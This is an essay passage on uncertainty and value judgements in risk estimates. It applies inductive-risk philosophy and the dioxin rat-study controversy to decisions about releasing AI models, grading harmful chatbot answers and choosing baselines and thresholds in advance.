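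Forecasters who make many predictions have another way to reduce the problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that two models can fit the data on a large collection of reference classes and still disagree widely about individuals. Roth and Tolbert explain how to use the disagreement. Analysts gather the cases where one model's forecast is well above the other's and look up what happened. Suppose one model gave these cases an average chance of 10% and the other 30%. If the event occurred in 28% of them, the lower forecast is clearly wrong about this group, and the analysts can correct that model. If it occurred in 20%, both models are off by ten points. Each round improves at least one model, and the analysts repeat the process until the two rarely disagree by much.

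Roth and Tolbert's formula gives a rough estimate of the data needed. If both models start with an average squared error of at most 0.1, about 34,000 observations should bring them within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases, ignoring constant factors. A hospital that predicts readmissions could collect that many.

The two faults are much harder to tell apart when people make a decision only once. Höltgen discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation, and doctors who compared her with a different group might have given her a different figure. Someone choosing a treatment makes too few such decisions to expect calibration, and Höltgen suggests that more caution may be sensible in these cases.

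Releasing an unusually capable AI model is a similar decision. A company could count all its earlier releases, none of which caused a catastrophe, but 30 safe releases are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of nearly 10% per release. It could instead count only releases of models with the same dangerous ability, but there may be none. No amount of past data shows which class is right for the new model. The company can at least publish the estimate for each plausible class and state which one it relied on.

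### How much evidence is enough

Thresholds raise a different difficulty, which Rudner (1953) set out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on "how serious a mistake would be". People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk".

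If Rudner is right, experts cannot decide by measurement alone that an AI model is safe enough to release. Suppose the only choice is between releasing a model and delaying it. Releasing it is better on average if

probability that it is dangerous < cost of a needless delay / (cost of a needless delay + cost of a harmful release)

If a harmful release is nine times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. Two experts can therefore agree that the probability is 1% and still disagree about releasing the model, and further tests of the model won't settle their disagreement. The customary 95% confidence level reflects a similar judgement. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

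Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to decide whether to act on a hypothesis, rather than accept or reject it themselves. Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician who wants to vaccinate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys. A scientist who called the batch "safe" or "unsafe" could not serve both, but each could use the probability to decide. In AI safety, this would mean that testers supply the estimate and a legislature or a company's board sets the threshold.

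Rudner had already answered this proposal by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and so must again have decided that the evidence was strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks don't attach probabilities to their laws. Reporting a range, such as 0.5% to 3%, reduces the problem, but somebody still has to decide when to stop testing and publish the range, and that depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion, arguing that scientists who advise governments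 cannot, for practical reasons, avoid value judgements.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas finds such judgements even earlier, before anyone has a probability to report. In a 1978 study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Some of the growths were borderline. Counting all of these as cancer may make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which leads to needlessly strict regulation, while counting none may leave the public with too little protection. Pathologists cannot tell from a slide which error is worse, and a regulator who receives only the final risk estimate won't know which rule they followed.

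Assumptions about low doses had even larger effects. Some countries assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, while others, including the United States, assumed that even the smallest dose carries some risk. The first group allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment. The Dow study could not show which assumption was right, because it had only about 50 female rats at each dose. If a low dose caused cancer in one extra rat in a hundred, there would be a 61% chance that it caused no extra cancers in a group of 50.

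People who grade chatbots' answers also face borderline cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are clearly harmful and another 30 are borderline. The harmful rate is 2% or 5%, depending on the rule for borderline answers. The sampling margin around the 2% figure is only 0.9 percentage points, so the choice of rule matters more than sampling error. Regrading would correct ordinary slips, but it wouldn't help if careful graders disagreed about what "harmful" means.

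The graders can, however, report both figures and explain the rule behind each, so that the people responsible for the decision can choose between them. This preserves much of Jeffrey's proposal, but not all of it, because a typical test involves many such choices. Ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 possible versions of a result, which is more than anyone will read. Testers have to decide which choices deserve a second figure, and that decision is partly a judgement about which errors matter.

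### When one fault leads to the other

A measure can also develop a new fault after an overseer has checked it, as reward models do under Goodhart's law. Whenever somebody starts to train a model or pay people according to a measure, an overseer therefore needs to check again whether more data would close the gap.

An overseer with a stake in the result can also choose a baseline after seeing the estimate, so that the estimate looks acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues list the baselines that AI developers use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose a new model has a one-in-three chance of looking acceptable against each of these four, and the results are independent. A company that chooses its baseline afterwards then has an 80% chance (1 − (2/3)^4) of finding at least one that makes the model look acceptable,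 and the comparison it publishes will be accurate. Real baselines overlap, so the actual advantage is probably smaller, but readers can't tell how many other comparisons the company tried.

People with a stake in the result can also have the estimate itself redone. In 1990 seven pathologists re-examined the slides from the Dow study at the request of the paper industry. They had trouble agreeing on how to classify the growths and resorted to majority votes. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules because of the new results. But there was also a scientific reason to look again, because in the mid-1980s specialists had changed how they classified liver abnormalities in rats. Outsiders find it hard to tell a good reason from a convenient one in such cases, as they did when Anthropic revised its research threshold.

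Douglas supports hiding from pathologists which animals had received dioxin, to protect against bias, but points out that this could not fully work here. The two higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, and most of the borderline growths were on them. People who grade AI models may similarly recognise a model by its style. Blinding also can't prevent a company from choosing a convenient baseline after the grading is over.

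A better protection is to fix the estimate's method and its reference point before the results come in. Jeffrey describes the statistician Abraham Wald's early version of this idea. Before inspecting anything, the investigator chooses a rule that assigns a conclusion to every possible result. With two hypotheses and one item that is either defective or not, there are four possible rules, and two of them give the same conclusion whatever the inspection shows. Writing the rule down first makes it obvious when the result can't change the conclusion. If a company can't name a test result that would delay a release, its tests don't influence the decision.

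For an AI model, such a rule would have to cover the quantity, the baseline, the threshold, the treatment of borderline answers, and what happens if the result is unclear. A regulator can also set part of this rule for a whole industry. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the art. A company bound by that principle can't choose a more convenient kind of baseline, though it may still argue about what the state of the art is.

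The drawback is that the first choice may be mistaken. Suppose a company commits for a year to act only if more than 10% of its chatbot's answers are harmful. After a month it learns that serious damage starts at 3%. If the true rate is 5% and the chatbot gives a million answers a month, waiting until the end of the year would mean another 550,000 harmful answers. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing standards tend to treat setting objectives as an early step while also recommending continuous revision. This tension is especially strong for the most advanced AI, because a company may not know enough at the start to choose its objectives well. Similarly, if the pathologists had committed permanently in 1978 to one way of classifying rat livers, they would have had to keep using it after specialists replaced it.

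One compromise is to let a company tighten a threshold immediately but loosen it only with notice and the approval of someone with no stake in the result. In the example, the company could lower its threshold to 3% as soon as it learned about the damage. But a company that expects trouble loosening a threshold later has a reason to start with a lenient one or give no number at all. It can also be hard to tell whether a change tightens or loosens a threshold. Anthropic's new threshold for biological weapons, for example, is stricter than the old one in one respect and looser in another. In such a case, the company could keep the old wording for models it has already tested and apply the new wording only to later ones, though it would then have to use two thresholds for a while.
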